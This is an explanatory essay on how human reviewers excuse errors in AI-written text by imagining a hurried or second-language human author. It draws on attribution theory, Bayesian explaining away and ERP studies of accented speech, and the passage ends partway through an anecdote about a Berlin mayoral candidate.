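# How human judges explain away AI errors by imagining a human author

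## What it means to explain away an error

People who read AI output sometimes explain its errors by imagining a human author whose circumstances caused them. They might attribute a mistake to haste, typing on a phone, or having learned the language late. This habit matters most when people read AI output to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists human oversight among the safeguards used once a system is running, and that oversight is less reliable when checkers draw the wrong conclusions from the errors they notice.

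Suppose an AI has written a report on a flood-relief programme, and a reviewer at a charity is checking it. She finds the phrase "the committee made a strong discussion", and two lines later the report says the main grant was signed in 2017, when she knows it was 2019. "Written in a hurry by someone whose first language is not English," she thinks. She corrects both errors and reads on.

The reviewer is an *evaluator*, anyone who reads or hears output and judges its origin, quality or safety. The hurried writer she pictures is an *imagined author*, a human who an evaluator supposes wrote a text and whose traits would account for its flaws. She uses this figure for *explaining away*, which means believing less in one cause of what she sees because another cause already accounts for it.

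### Three mistakes in one thought

Her thought can contain three mistakes. One is in her *origin judgement*, the decision about whether a person or an AI produced the output. She is wrong about who wrote the report.

She also judges how much the flaws matter, which is her *severity judgement*. She might have sent the report back over the wrong date if she had known that a machine wrote it. But she imagines a tired colleague working in a foreign language, so she makes an *allowance*, giving the flaw less weight because of its supposed cause.

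She also forms a *diagnosis*, a belief about what produced the flaw and therefore where else to expect one. If she blames haste and shaky English, she will expect more odd phrases, some typing slips and perhaps a careless last page. But a language model can put a wrong date into a flawless sentence, because it can generate a plausible year without drawing on any record, and the next invented fact may be in the best-written paragraph of the report. Of the three mistakes, this one probably does her the most harm, because her diagnosis guides her search for all the other errors, while her severity judgement concerns one she has already found and corrected.

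Making an allowance is not always a mistake. "Made a strong discussion" does no harm in an internal report, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But in the example, the reviewer applies one explanation to two flaws. A second language explains the phrase well but hardly explains the date, since someone who learned English at thirty can know when a grant was signed as well as anyone. Haste could explain the date, but the reviewer never asks which part of her explanation accounts for which flaw.

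The mistakes can also occur separately. A different reviewer might wrongly believe that a colleague wrote the report but still check every date in it against the files, so his mistake about its origin doesn't lead to the other two. The evaluator who knows that a machine wrote the text matters more to anyone who oversees AI. She can still dismiss the wrong date as a minor slip, the sort anybody makes at the end of a long day. Or she can treat the error as serious but misdiagnose it, by supposing that the model "mistyped" one year and that the other figures are therefore sound. Telling people that a text came from an AI prevents the mistake about origin, but not necessarily the other two.

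### Attribution theory

Attribution theory is the branch of social psychology that studies how people settle on causes for what they and others do. It goes back to the Austrian-born psychologist Fritz Heider, who started with the perception of objects. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, describe his 1920 doctoral thesis, which dealt with how perceivers get from sensations back to things. People looking at a house say they see a house, even though what reaches their eyes is sunlight. Heider called this reconstruction of a thing from its effects on a medium "attribution". A reader does something similar when she works back from the words on a page to a writer.

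Heider later extended the idea to the perception of people. In his 1958 book, he observed that common sense traces the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) treats this as Heider's most fundamental causal distinction. The reviewer's explanation uses both kinds of factor, since the writer's English is in the person and the deadline is in the environment. Malle and Ickes object that later researchers overemphasized this distinction. They argue that Heider cared more about whether people see an act as intended or unintended. Haste and poor English both make the wrong date an accident, so a reviewer who accepts these explanations has no reason to ask whether anything put it there on purpose.

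One of Heider's experiments resembles reading machine output. In 1944 he and his student Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all of them described the shapes as agents that loved, fought and made up. Malle and Ickes note that, according to Heider's autobiography, he had planned the film with a small triangle and a circle as lovers or friends and a big triangle as a bully. The viewers were therefore partly recovering a story that a person had put there, although psychologists usually cite the experiment as proof that people project minds onto anything that moves in the right way. Reading AI text may involve a similar mix of projection and recovery. No hurried person wrote the flood report, but the model that produced it learned from many people who wrote in a hurry or in a second language, and their habits can surface in its prose.

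In a later overview of his theory, Weiner notes that people search for causes especially when an event is both negative and unexpected. Drivers, for example, ask why only when the car fails to start. A glaring error in an otherwise fluent report is both negative and unexpected, so it is a natural place for an evaluator to begin inventing an author.

### Discounting

The most relevant part of the theory here is the discounting principle of the American psychologist Harold Kelley. He wrote in 1973 that the role of a given cause "is discounted if other plausible causes are also present" (quoted in DiVitto and McArthur, 1978). Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate the principle with a wet lawn. You have installed a new sprinkler system, and in the morning the grass is wet, so you conclude that the system worked. Then you read in the newspaper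 that it rained overnight, and you become less confident. The rain did nothing to stop the sprinklers, but it accounts for the wet grass, which is now only weak evidence that they worked.

You start with some degree of confidence that the sprinklers ran. Seeing the wet grass raises it, and learning that it rained lowers it again. Khemlani and Oppenheimer reserve "explaining away" for a fall back to the starting level and "discounting" for a fall below it, though they add that many psychologists use the terms interchangeably. The broad sense, any lowering of belief, suits the evaluator's case better. Rain and sprinklers can both have wet the grass, but a human author rules out an AI author unless the two wrote the report together. Good evidence of a human author should therefore push her belief in an AI author below where it started. How far it should fall depends on probabilities, including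 how common each kind of text is in what she reads.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer draw another distinction that fits the three mistakes fairly well. A person can discount the *presence* of a cause, concluding that the sprinklers never ran. Or she can accept that the cause was present but discount its *strength*, crediting or blaming something else in the chain. A reviewer who thinks a colleague wrote the report discounts the presence of an AI, while one who knows an AI wrote it can only discount its part in the flaw. She might decide, for example, that the person who typed the request was careless, and so never consider that the model invents dates.

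Shaklee and Fischhoff (1978), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, tested how readily people discount and found that Kelley's formula is not precise enough. They wrote 24 one-sentence descriptions of events and paired each with two facts that could have caused the event. In one, Susan donates $25 to a cancer research fund, and the two facts are that someone close to her recently died of cancer and that she often gives money to charity. The 165 participants rated, from 0 to 1, the probability that a fact had contributed to the event. Some saw only one of the two facts, and others saw both. Another group saw both, was told that one had definitely contributed, and rated the other.

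The mere presence of a second candidate made no difference, as average ratings with one fact and with two were within 0.01 of each other. But when participants knew that one cause had played a part, they rated the other lower in 44 of 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. In a follow-up with 162 people, Shaklee and Fischhoff asked how likely a cause was to have been present at all, which is closer to an origin judgement. Knowing that another cause was present lowered this rating in 37 of 48 comparisons, by 0.09 on average. They concluded that people look for one sufficient cause and dismiss the rest once they have it.

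If that carries over to AI text, a reviewer who only wonders whether the writer was in a hurry should not explain much away. The problem starts when she treats the hurried writer as a fact. But the experimenters told their participants which cause was at work, while the reviewer invented the writer herself. The examples of the wet lawn and Susan's donation don't show whether evaluators treat a cause they invented the way these participants treated a stated fact, and much of the case for the habit depends on that.

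People also don't always discount. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report an earlier review by the psychologist John McClure, who argued that discounting is less common than researchers assumed and that the design of the questionnaires produced some of the evidence for it. If the only scale runs from "the person" to "the situation", respondents can't give more weight to one without giving less to the other. A study that asked readers to place a flaw on a scale from "the writer's English" to "AI" would have the same problem.

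### What the supposed cause changes

Discounting describes how an evaluator who imagines an author gives less weight to other causes of the error. It does not explain what she does next, which depends on the traits she has given this author. Weiner sorts perceived causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they last, and whether the person can control them.

People expect an outcome to recur if they think its cause will last. Weiner cites research on dissatisfied customers, in which those who blamed a bad company expected more bad products and wanted their money back, while those who blamed one bad shipment expected the next to be fine and were happy with an exchange. Similarly, a reviewer who blames a wrong date on haste has chosen a temporary cause, so she would not expect the same problem in the writer's next text. If she instead blames an error on writing in a second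 language, she should expect to see the effects again, because that cause lasts longer than a deadline, but she will expect them in the phrasing. Weiner also considered whether people sort causes by how widely they apply, as low intelligence affects more subjects than low mathematical ability does. He left the question open because no study had yet found people using that property. It would be the important property for diagnosing an error, because the evaluator needs to know which other parts of the text the same cause can affect.

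In Weiner's account, people feel anger when someone could have avoided a failure and pity when he couldn't, so they punish lack of effort but not lack of ability. A reviewer who imagines a second-language writer would therefore feel pity. If she imagines haste, she could feel either, depending on whether she pictures a careless colleague or an overworked one. Her reaction can decide whether she lets the error go, even though it has no bearing on whether the grant was signed in 2017. Weiner cautions that these links between cause and feeling are common but don't always hold.

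### Two other ways an error gets through

An error can get past a checker who has explained nothing away, and in the finished work the result looks the same.

A reviewer may never see an error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software for security holes, describes two ways people err through *automation bias*, the usual name for uncritical reliance on an automated aid. They follow wrong advice, or they miss problems that the aid did not flag. Misses often come from inattention, and *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people gave less attention to whatever a machine was handling for them. The reviewer in the example was attentive enough to notice that the date was wrong, and she had a theory about it.

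She may also trust the answer because it came from a machine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong or giving the system work it should not have, and attributes the problem to misplaced trust or expectations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) borrows one way to measure it from medical research, which is to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then adopts the system's wrong answer. The reviewer did not do this. She corrected the date, and her leniency was toward a human author she had imagined.

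Labeling a text as AI-written should strengthen one habit and weaken the other. People who over-trust machines would check the text less carefully, while people who excuse errors by imagining a human author would have less reason to imagine one. An experiment that counts only the errors evaluators let through, without recording which ones they noticed and how they explained them, cannot distinguish the two habits.

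### The kinds of evidence

The attribution experiments dealt with donations and lost tennis matches, so applying their findings to AI output is an inference. Most of the other relevant research is also indirect. Psychologists and linguists have studied how listeners judge accented speech, and how readers judge written errors when they know, or think they know, the cause. Other researchers have asked people to tell AI text from human text and give their reasons, or have had teachers grade essays. The evidence also includes conversations and submissions in which someone presented an AI as a person, and audits of AI-text detectors, the programs that estimate whether a language model generated a text. Very few studies come close to a direct test, which would give evaluators flawed AI output, vary what they believe about its author, and record all three judgements: where the text came from, how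 much the flaw matters and where the next one is likely to be.

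## When an imagined author is a reasonable inference

The charity reviewer was wrong about who wrote the flood report, but she may still have reasoned well. Many people write reports in a second language or against a deadline, which can lead to odd phrasing. If most of the reports on her desk come from people, an odd phrase probably comes from one of them. Probability theory can show how much such a phrase should change her belief about who wrote the report, and at what point she starts using an imagined author to explain too much.

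### Bayes' rule with three sources

Suppose a text has one of three sources. N is a careful, fluent human. L is a human who writes in a second language or in a hurry. M is an AI. Before she reads a word, the reviewer has some degree of belief in each, her *prior*, which ought to match the *base rate*: the share of items in the stream she reads that come from that source. Then she notices a flaw. For each source she needs the chance that a text from it would contain such a flaw. Bayes' rule combines the two:

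P(M | flaw) = P(M) × P(flaw | M) ÷ [P(N) × P(flaw | N) + P(L) × P(flaw | L) + P(M) × P(flaw | M)]

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is how often AI texts with this flaw appear in the stream, and the denominator is how often texts with this flaw appear from any source.

Here is the calculation for an unidiomatic phrase such as "made a strong discussion". All the numbers here and in the variations are invented.

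| Source | Belief before | Chance of the phrase | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, careful fluent human | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 15% |
| L, second-language or hurried human | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 73% |
| M, AI | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 12% |

The phrase should lower the reviewer's belief that an AI wrote the report from 20% to about 12%. It does favour an AI over a careful human, who is less likely to write it. But second-language and hurried writers use it six times as often as the AI does, so most of her belief should go to them.

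A reader who never considers L comes to the opposite conclusion. She starts with a 75% probability that the author is a careful human and 25% that it is an AI, and the same phrase raises the probability of M to about 45%. She has imagined too few kinds of human author, so some of the people she now suspects of using AI are people who learned English late.

Given these chances, the mix of human writers determines whether the phrase counts for or against AI. The phrase lowers the probability of M whenever second-language and hurried writers make up more than about 11% of the humans, and in the example they make up a quarter. The share of AI text doesn't affect whether the probability rises or falls, but it largely determines the final value. In a stream that is 80% AI (N 0.15, L 0.05, M 0.80), the phrase lowers the probability of M only from 80% to about 69%. The reviewer should then give more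 weight to a human author than before, while still thinking a machine is the more likely source.

The kind of flaw matters at least as much. One example is a fabricated reference, a citation of a work that doesn't exist. If the chance of one is 0.005 for N, 0.01 for L and 0.10 for M, then under the first set of priors, finding one raises belief in M from 20% to 80%.

### Explaining away in Pearl's sense

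The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to establish the term "explaining away". He wanted expert systems to weigh causes against each other as people do. In *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, Kim and Pearl (1983) describe a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Driving home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and he remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. He now thinks a burglary less likely. If he had heard the news before the neighbour phoned, it would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was, because only the ringing alarm connects the two events.

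Pearl's 1988 version, which *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes, is more general. If either of two facts would imply a third, and the third is true, then learning that one of the two holds should weaken belief in the other. Kelley's discounting principle is much the same idea applied to judgements about people.

Kim and Pearl stress that a burglary and an earthquake can happen on the same night. The three-source example doesn't allow for this, because it treats N, L and M as mutually exclusive, so more belief in one means less in the others. That is reasonable for a text with a single author, but a lot of text no longer has one. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) sorts reviews into human-written and AI-generated, but concedes that this oversimplifies, because many reviewers probably make the scientific judgements themselves and have an AI polish the prose.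 When a person and an AI may both have worked on a text, signs of a human author are poor evidence that no AI was involved.

One cause of an effect can even be evidence for another. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) sets out when explaining away applies to two causes that are independent before the effect is observed. It applies if the chance of the effect with both causes present, multiplied by its chance with neither, is smaller than the product of its chances with each cause alone. If it is larger, finding one cause makes the other more likely. The paper's example is a fire, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. Once you know there was a fire, finding flammable material makes an ignition source more likely.

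A fabricated reference in a finished report could work like the fire, because a model has to invent it and a person has to let it through. So if the reviewer finds one and then learns that her colleague was in a hurry, she should suspect AI more than before, even though her own explanation had haste as an alternative to AI.

Causes that tend to occur together can have a similar effect. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two kinds of mosquito that carry the same fever. If both rarely bite but nearly always bite together, a patient who learns that one has bitten him should think a bite from the other more likely. Hurried people may well use AI more often than others, which would be another reason not to treat haste as a rival explanation.

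### Reading through noise

Readers also use something like Bayes' rule on the words themselves. In the *noisy-channel* account of comprehension, a sentence can get damaged on its way from the writer's mind to the reader's, and the reader works out what the writer meant. She weighs how likely anyone is to mean a given sentence against how likely that sentence is to turn into the one on the page:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → perceived)

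Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) give the example "The mother gave the candle the daughter" in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*. Its literal meaning is that the candle received the daughter. Hardly anyone would want to say that, and a writer could produce the sentence by leaving "to" out of "The mother gave the candle to the daughter", so many readers conclude that the daughter got the candle.

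Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested four predictions of the account, and all four held. Readers lean towards plausible meanings, especially when few edits separate them from the words on the page. They suppose more readily that a word has been dropped than that one has been added, because an extra word could have been any word in the language, so any particular insertion is improbable. They depart from the literal sentence more often when they think the channel is noisy, which the experimenters tested by putting misspellings, swapped words and other errors into the surrounding sentences. They depart from it less often when strange meanings are common in what they are reading.

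None of those sentences was labelled as AI output, so applying the result to evaluators is an inference, but it suggests how imagining an author could lead them to excuse errors. A reviewer who pictures a second-language writer expects more slips between what the writer meant and what they wrote, so she mentally corrects more of what she reads. Her correction is probably right for "made a strong discussion", but correcting the wrong grant date means assuming that the writer knew it was 2019 and typed 2017 by mistake.

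Every such repair assumes a sound original. A fabricated reference has none, but it can look much like a damaged copy of a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of citations in computing-education papers, describes a fabricated reference with a real title and the correct venue, but every author listed was wrong, though all were prominent in the field. A charitable reader would assume that someone had mixed up two bibliography entries, and might even correct the reference.

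The evaluator may not notice that she has mentally corrected an error. Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues point out in *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment* that readers are often unaware that they have interpreted a sentence differently from what it literally says. If so, she will miss some flaws that could have been evidence of who wrote the text.

### Three ways the inference fails

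**An old impression of the web underestimates how common AI text is.** Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies it was roughly 11% that month. Someone who formed her impression of the web then and hasn't revised it assumes less than half the current rate.

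There is also no single rate of AI text to learn. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and at 27.5% on the least central, such as small businesses and personal pages. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis of English-language pages, gives 10% for July 2026. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors and covered all languages. These differences may not explain the whole gap. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reports that Pew's figure is above a third for pages published since ChatGPT's launch. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found AI text in only 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles, counting from January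 2022.

None of these is the rate for reports at a charity, and that rate could jump within a week if the office adopts a drafting tool. Suppose the reviewer still thinks that an AI writes 5% of the reports she reviews, when the true share is 80% and the mix of human writers hasn't changed. She applies the rule correctly after seeing the odd phrase, but because her estimate is out of date, her belief in M is about 3% when it should be 69%.

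How often AI makes each kind of error also changes over time. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test of 636 references from two OpenAI models, in which researchers found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. A reader who learned what AI errors look like from one model may misjudge how often the next one makes them.

**The judge uses the human cause to explain flaws it does not produce.** Suppose the flood report contains both the odd phrase and a fabricated reference, and that within each source the two flaws occur independently. The reviewer's belief in M should fall from 20% to 12% when she reads the phrase, then rise to about 60% when she finds the reference. But suppose she also attributes the reference to her imagined author, as if second-language and hurried writers made up references as often as an AI does. Her belief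 then rises only to about 14%, even though the reference is the most informative flaw in the report.

She does worse still if she treats the imagined author as a fact. The phrase justified 73% belief in L. If she rounds that up to certainty, the probability of M drops to zero, and no later flaw can raise it, because Bayes' rule would only multiply that zero. This is a real worry because Shaklee and Fischhoff found that people tend to stop at one sufficient cause.

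There is decent evidence that poor English and deadlines don't produce many fabricated references. People wrote papers under both conditions long before language models existed, and their references seldom turned out to be invented. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues, who found a fabricated reference in about one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) traces a similar rise across four large collections of papers, steepest from 2024 on and most pronounced in manuscripts with signs of AI-assisted writing. In *Testing Our Foundations*, all the cases that the auditors could verify came from the most recent papers, and at the largest conference they rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. The made-up figure of 0.005 for a careful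 human therefore looks too high, at least for published research. Nobody seems to have counted fabricated references in internal reports.

A reference that the reviewer can't find is weaker evidence than one that doesn't exist. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. A re-check of the source files put the rate at about 0.14%, and the other apparent phantoms were errors in how the citations had been extracted and classified. If the reviewer in the worked example fails to find a genuine reference in one text out of twenty, whoever wrote it, an unfindable reference raises M to about 39%, while a fabricated one would raise it to 80%.

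**The allowance persists after a human author is ruled out.** Once the reviewer knows that an AI wrote the whole report, M is 1 and L is 0. The odd phrase can't raise L above 0, so any allowance or diagnosis that depended on L is no longer supported.

A text with mixed authorship complicates this. If a colleague edited the AI's draft, L has some probability for the sentences he edited and none for the others, so the reviewer would need to know which are which. The arithmetic shows only that evaluators would be making a mistake if they kept an allowance after learning the source, not how often they do so.

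### Is it a bias at all?

A sceptic could argue that imagining a human author is sensible. Many writers do make these errors, so a reader who first thinks of a human author is using what she knows about people.

For odd phrasing, the sceptic is largely right. With the first set of numbers, a reviewer who infers a human author from the phrase will be right about seven times in eight, and the remaining mistake doesn't mean she reasoned badly. Even in the stream that is 80% AI, the phrase should make her think a human author is slightly more likely than she did before. Readers also seem fairly good at adjusting their expectations to the source, since Ryskin and colleagues found that people learn which types of error are typical of what they are reading.

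Cruz and colleagues report a finding that supports the sceptic. People do explain away, but they tend to do it less than the probabilities warrant. If evaluators behave the same way, an odd phrase will lower their belief that an AI wrote the text too little, whereas the worry here is that it lowers it too much. But experimenters in this field usually spell out the possible causes, as Cruz and colleagues did with the mosquitoes. An evaluator has to come up with the causes herself, and she can go wrong by leaving one out or by attributing the wrong flaws to it.

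Imagining a human author is harder to defend on base rates. A reviewer whose office switched to AI drafts without telling her is uninformed, and it would be unfair to call her biased. A manager who bought the drafting tool and still imagines that a colleague wrote every clumsy sentence could fairly be called biased. The defence mostly fails for the fabricated reference, because few human writers make that error. It fails completely once the evaluator knows that an AI wrote the whole text.

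The sceptic is also defending only the judgement about who wrote the report. Someone who thinks a colleague probably wrote it may still have reason to check it. At 12%, about one such report in eight came from an AI, and looking up the other grant dates takes a few minutes.

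## Experiments on accented and non-native speech

One can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much allowance an evaluator should make for a second-language writer. Researchers have mostly used speech to study how much allowance people actually make, and for which errors. A foreign accent reveals almost at once that someone learned the language late, so an experimenter can record the same mistake in a native and a foreign accent and compare how listeners react. All but one of these experiments used human speakers, so applying their results to AI output is an inference. In the exception, researchers attributed written sentences to either a language model or a human.

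### Two brain responses

Many of these experiments measure *event-related potentials* (ERPs). A listener wears a cap of electrodes that pick up small voltages on the scalp. Other brain activity hides the response to any single word, so researchers play many sentences of the same kind, align the recordings to the start of the crucial word, and average them. The result is a wave with a few reliable bumps.

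The *N400* is a negative bump that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word starts. It is larger when the word's meaning fits badly with what came before, as "evening" does in "I put a thick evening on my bed". The *P600* is a later, positive bump that typically follows a grammatical error. Researchers usually take it as a sign that the listener is reanalysing or repairing the sentence, but some suspect it is a more general response to improbable events. On that view, a missing P600 would mean that the error didn't surprise the listener, and it would be weaker evidence about whether they repaired it.

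### Dutch errors in two voices

*When One Person's Mistake Is Another's Standard Usage* (Hanulíková, van Alphen and colleagues, 2012) used errors in grammatical gender, which Dutch people associate with foreigners. Every Dutch noun has one of two genders, which determines whether it takes *de* or *het* and how some adjectives end. Turkish has no grammatical gender, and in some samples Turkish learners of Dutch left out gender marking or got it wrong up to 67% of the time. Dutch television comedy uses the mistake as a stereotype.

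The experimenters recorded two women, a native Dutch speaker and a Turkish woman who spoke fluent Dutch with a clear accent, reading the same sentences with and without errors. They tested 34 Dutch students and analysed data from 30. Each student heard 344 sentences, of which 120 contained a gender error and 52 contained a word that made no sense in context. Each speaker read half of the sentences with each kind of error. The experimenters told the students only that two people would be talking about their lives, and asked them to listen for comprehension. Afterwards, 28 of the 34 students correctly said that the accented speaker came from Turkey.

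Gender errors produced a P600 when the native speaker made them but not when the Turkish speaker did, and this difference between the voices was statistically significant. The nonsense words produced an N400 of about the same size in both voices. The students were therefore following what the Turkish speaker meant, and responded differently only to her grammar.

The native speaker's errors produced a P600 in the first half of the session but not in the second. The Turkish speaker's errors didn't produce one even at the start. Hanulíková and colleagues suggest that the students already had years of experience with foreign speakers' errors, but had to learn during the session that this native speaker made them too. In an earlier experiment they cite, errors produced a much smaller P600 when they occurred in 80% of sentences than when they occurred in 20%.

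An evaluator who has read a hundred flawed AI reports may stop reacting to the flaws because she is used to them, so her lack of reaction doesn't show that she is imagining an author.

### Expected and unexpected errors

*Not all errors are the same* (Caffarra and Martin, 2019) tested whether listeners simply stop paying attention to grammar when they hear an accent, by comparing two kinds of error in Spanish. English speakers often get the gender of Spanish nouns wrong, saying *la color* for *el color*. They seldom get number wrong, as in *los color*, where a plural article goes with a singular noun. Native Spanish listeners heard both kinds of error from native speakers and from speakers with an English accent.

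When the speaker had a native accent, both types of error produced a P600. When the speaker had an English accent, the uncommon number errors still produced a P600, but the common gender errors produced an N400 instead. This is the most important result in the accent research for the question of imagined authors, because listeners seem to have excused only the error that the speaker's background would explain. If the accent had made them inattentive to grammar, the P600 should have disappeared for both types of error.

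A reviewer who judged text in the same way would do rather well. She would excuse "made a strong discussion" because she expects that sort of phrase from a second-language writer, but she would still notice the wrong grant date. Imagining such an author would do little harm, because she would excuse only the flaws that the author tends to produce.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether listeners always match their allowances so closely to the errors a foreign speaker is likely to make. Romero-Rivas, Martin and Costa (2015), in *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech*, played 20 Spanish listeners sentences with a nonsensical word, such as one about a breakfast of toast and "a hospital with a lot of milk". Some of the speakers were native, and the others had French, Greek, Italian or Japanese as their first language. Nonsense from both groups produced an N400, but only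 nonsense from native speakers produced the later positive response. Listeners have little reason to expect a learner of Spanish to confuse coffee with a hospital, so an allowance limited to likely errors should not have covered this one.

Kędzierska (2019), in *How does foreign accent affect template matching mechanisms?*, used fixed phrases with the wrong ending, such as the Polish equivalent of "hit below the stomach". Among the 25 listeners she analysed, these phrases produced an early negative response and then a P600 when a native speaker said them, but she found neither response when a Ukrainian speaker did. Learners are likely to botch idioms, so this result fits more easily with the idea that listeners make allowance for the particular errors they expect from a speaker. However, she analysed the two accents separately, so the contrast is weaker evidence than the direct comparison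 in the Dutch experiment.

Hanulíková and colleagues wondered whether the P600 to accented errors might return if listeners had to judge the grammar, as an evaluator does, and not just follow the meaning. In *L2 accent effect in the processing of grammatical and phonological errors*, Wesolek, Gulgowski and colleagues ran two experiments, asking 28 Germans and 27 Poles to judge each sentence. Gender errors in a foreign accent still produced no P600. The comparison is shaky, though, because native speakers' errors produced a P600 only in the second half of the German experiment and only in the first half of the Polish one. The Dutch pattern would predict the Polish result but not the German one.

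| Study | Accent | Error | P600 in native voice | P600 in foreign accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanulíková and colleagues | Turkish, in Dutch | Gender | Yes | No |
| Caffarra and Martin | English, in Spanish | Gender (common) | Yes | No |
| Caffarra and Martin | English, in Spanish | Number (uncommon) | Yes | Yes |
| Wesolek and colleagues | Polish, in German; German, in Polish | Gender | Yes, in one half of each session | No |
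| Romero-Rivas and colleagues | Four accents, in Spanish | Nonsensical word | Yes | No |
| Kędzierska | Ukrainian, in Polish | Wrong ending to a fixed phrase | Yes | No |

Only one experiment has a "yes" in the last column, so the ERP evidence that listeners fit their allowance to the speaker rests largely on that experiment. The other results are also compatible with a late response that fades for accented speech in general. General fading can't explain why number errors still produced a P600, so listeners probably do fit their allowance to the speaker. They may also tend to do less repair work whenever the speaker is foreign.

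Kędzierska describes a 2017 experiment by Grey and van Hell that points the other way. English listeners heard sentences with the wrong pronoun, such as one in which Thomas misses the bus and the speaker calls him "she". Listeners who recognised the speaker's Chinese accent as Asian responded to these errors in both the native and the foreign voice. Those who couldn't place the accent showed no response to the foreign speaker's errors. Spoken Mandarin has the same word for "he" and "she", so this error is typical of Mandarin speakers, and the listeners who recognised the accent should have been the most tolerant of it. Perhaps they were more used to the accent and processed it more like native speech.

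The allowance also depends on the listener. In *When A Nonnative Accent Lets You Spot All the Errors*, Gosselin, Martin and colleagues (2022) repeated the Spanish experiment with 30 English learners of Spanish as listeners. These learners showed a P600 to every kind of error in either accent, including the gender errors they were likely to make themselves. If the finding carries over to text, an evaluator working in her second language may be less inclined than a native speaker to let such errors pass.

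### Errors of meaning

The N400 matters here because most of the dangerous errors in AI output are errors of content, but the results are mixed. According to Romero-Rivas and colleagues, Goslin's team found smaller N400s at the ends of ordinary sentences when the speaker was foreign, and inferred that listeners were relying more on guessing what came next. *Listener characteristics modulate the semantic processing of native vs. foreign-accented speech* (Holt, Kung and Demuth, 2018) found no difference in the N400 to nonsensical words between Australian English and Mandarin-accented English. *The presence of a foreign accent introduces lexical integration difficulties* (Gosselin, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used mispronunciations that turned sentences into nonsense, and concluded that a foreign accent made the resulting words harder to fit into the sentence.

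On balance, listeners do seem to notice nonsense from a foreign speaker. But nonsense such as a thick evening on a bed is a poor substitute for a factual error such as a wrong grant date, which makes sense but is false. Earlier Dutch research used a closer equivalent, the sentence "Dutch trains are white", which Dutch people reject because they know the trains are yellow. To learn whether listeners excuse false facts as well as bad grammar from a foreign speaker, researchers would need to play sentences like that one in native and foreign accents to people who know the truth.

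### Hearing an error without holding it against the speaker

Listeners can hear the mistakes if they try, so an inability to hear them probably doesn't explain the missing P600. Before the Dutch experiment, 20 other students pressed a button whenever they noticed a grammatical error, and they caught 97% of the native speaker's errors and 93% of the Turkish speaker's.

Rett and White (2022), in *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers*, separated noticing from judging more clearly. Children aged five and six listened to two speakers naming familiar objects. One said things like "That is a duck", and the other said things like "That am a ball" or "That be a fork". Each speaker then gave the same made-up name, such as "mido", to a different unfamiliar toy, and the child chose which toy was the mido. Forty children heard two native speakers, and forty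 heard two speakers with Chinese accents.

When both speakers were native, children followed the grammatical one on 75% of trials. When both were foreign, they did so on 58%, which was not reliably better than guessing. The experimenter also asked which speaker had "said silly things". Children picked the ungrammatical speaker on 68% of trials with native voices and 75% with foreign ones, so they noticed the foreign speaker's errors just as well. But they gave those errors less weight when deciding whether she knew what a toy was called.

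This is an allowance in the full sense, and a sensible one, since saying "that am" has little to do with knowing the names of toys. Rett and White suggest that children may attribute both the accent and the errors to the speaker being from somewhere else, and so infer nothing more about her knowledge from the errors, which Kelley would have called discounting.

In a second experiment, 40 children heard two foreign speakers, one of whom put her words in the wrong order. This time the children preferred the grammatical speaker. That resembles the Spanish result, but scrambled word order may be a worse error as well as a less expected one.

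### Hearing errors that are not there

If listeners expect mistakes from foreign speakers, they might also hear mistakes that nobody made. In 2014 Raed Saleh, who was born in Palestine and came to Germany as a small child, took part in a television debate as a candidate for mayor of Berlin. Afterwards, people criticised his German for its many grammatical errors. A journalist counted one error every 140 words, compared with one every 34 for the German host.

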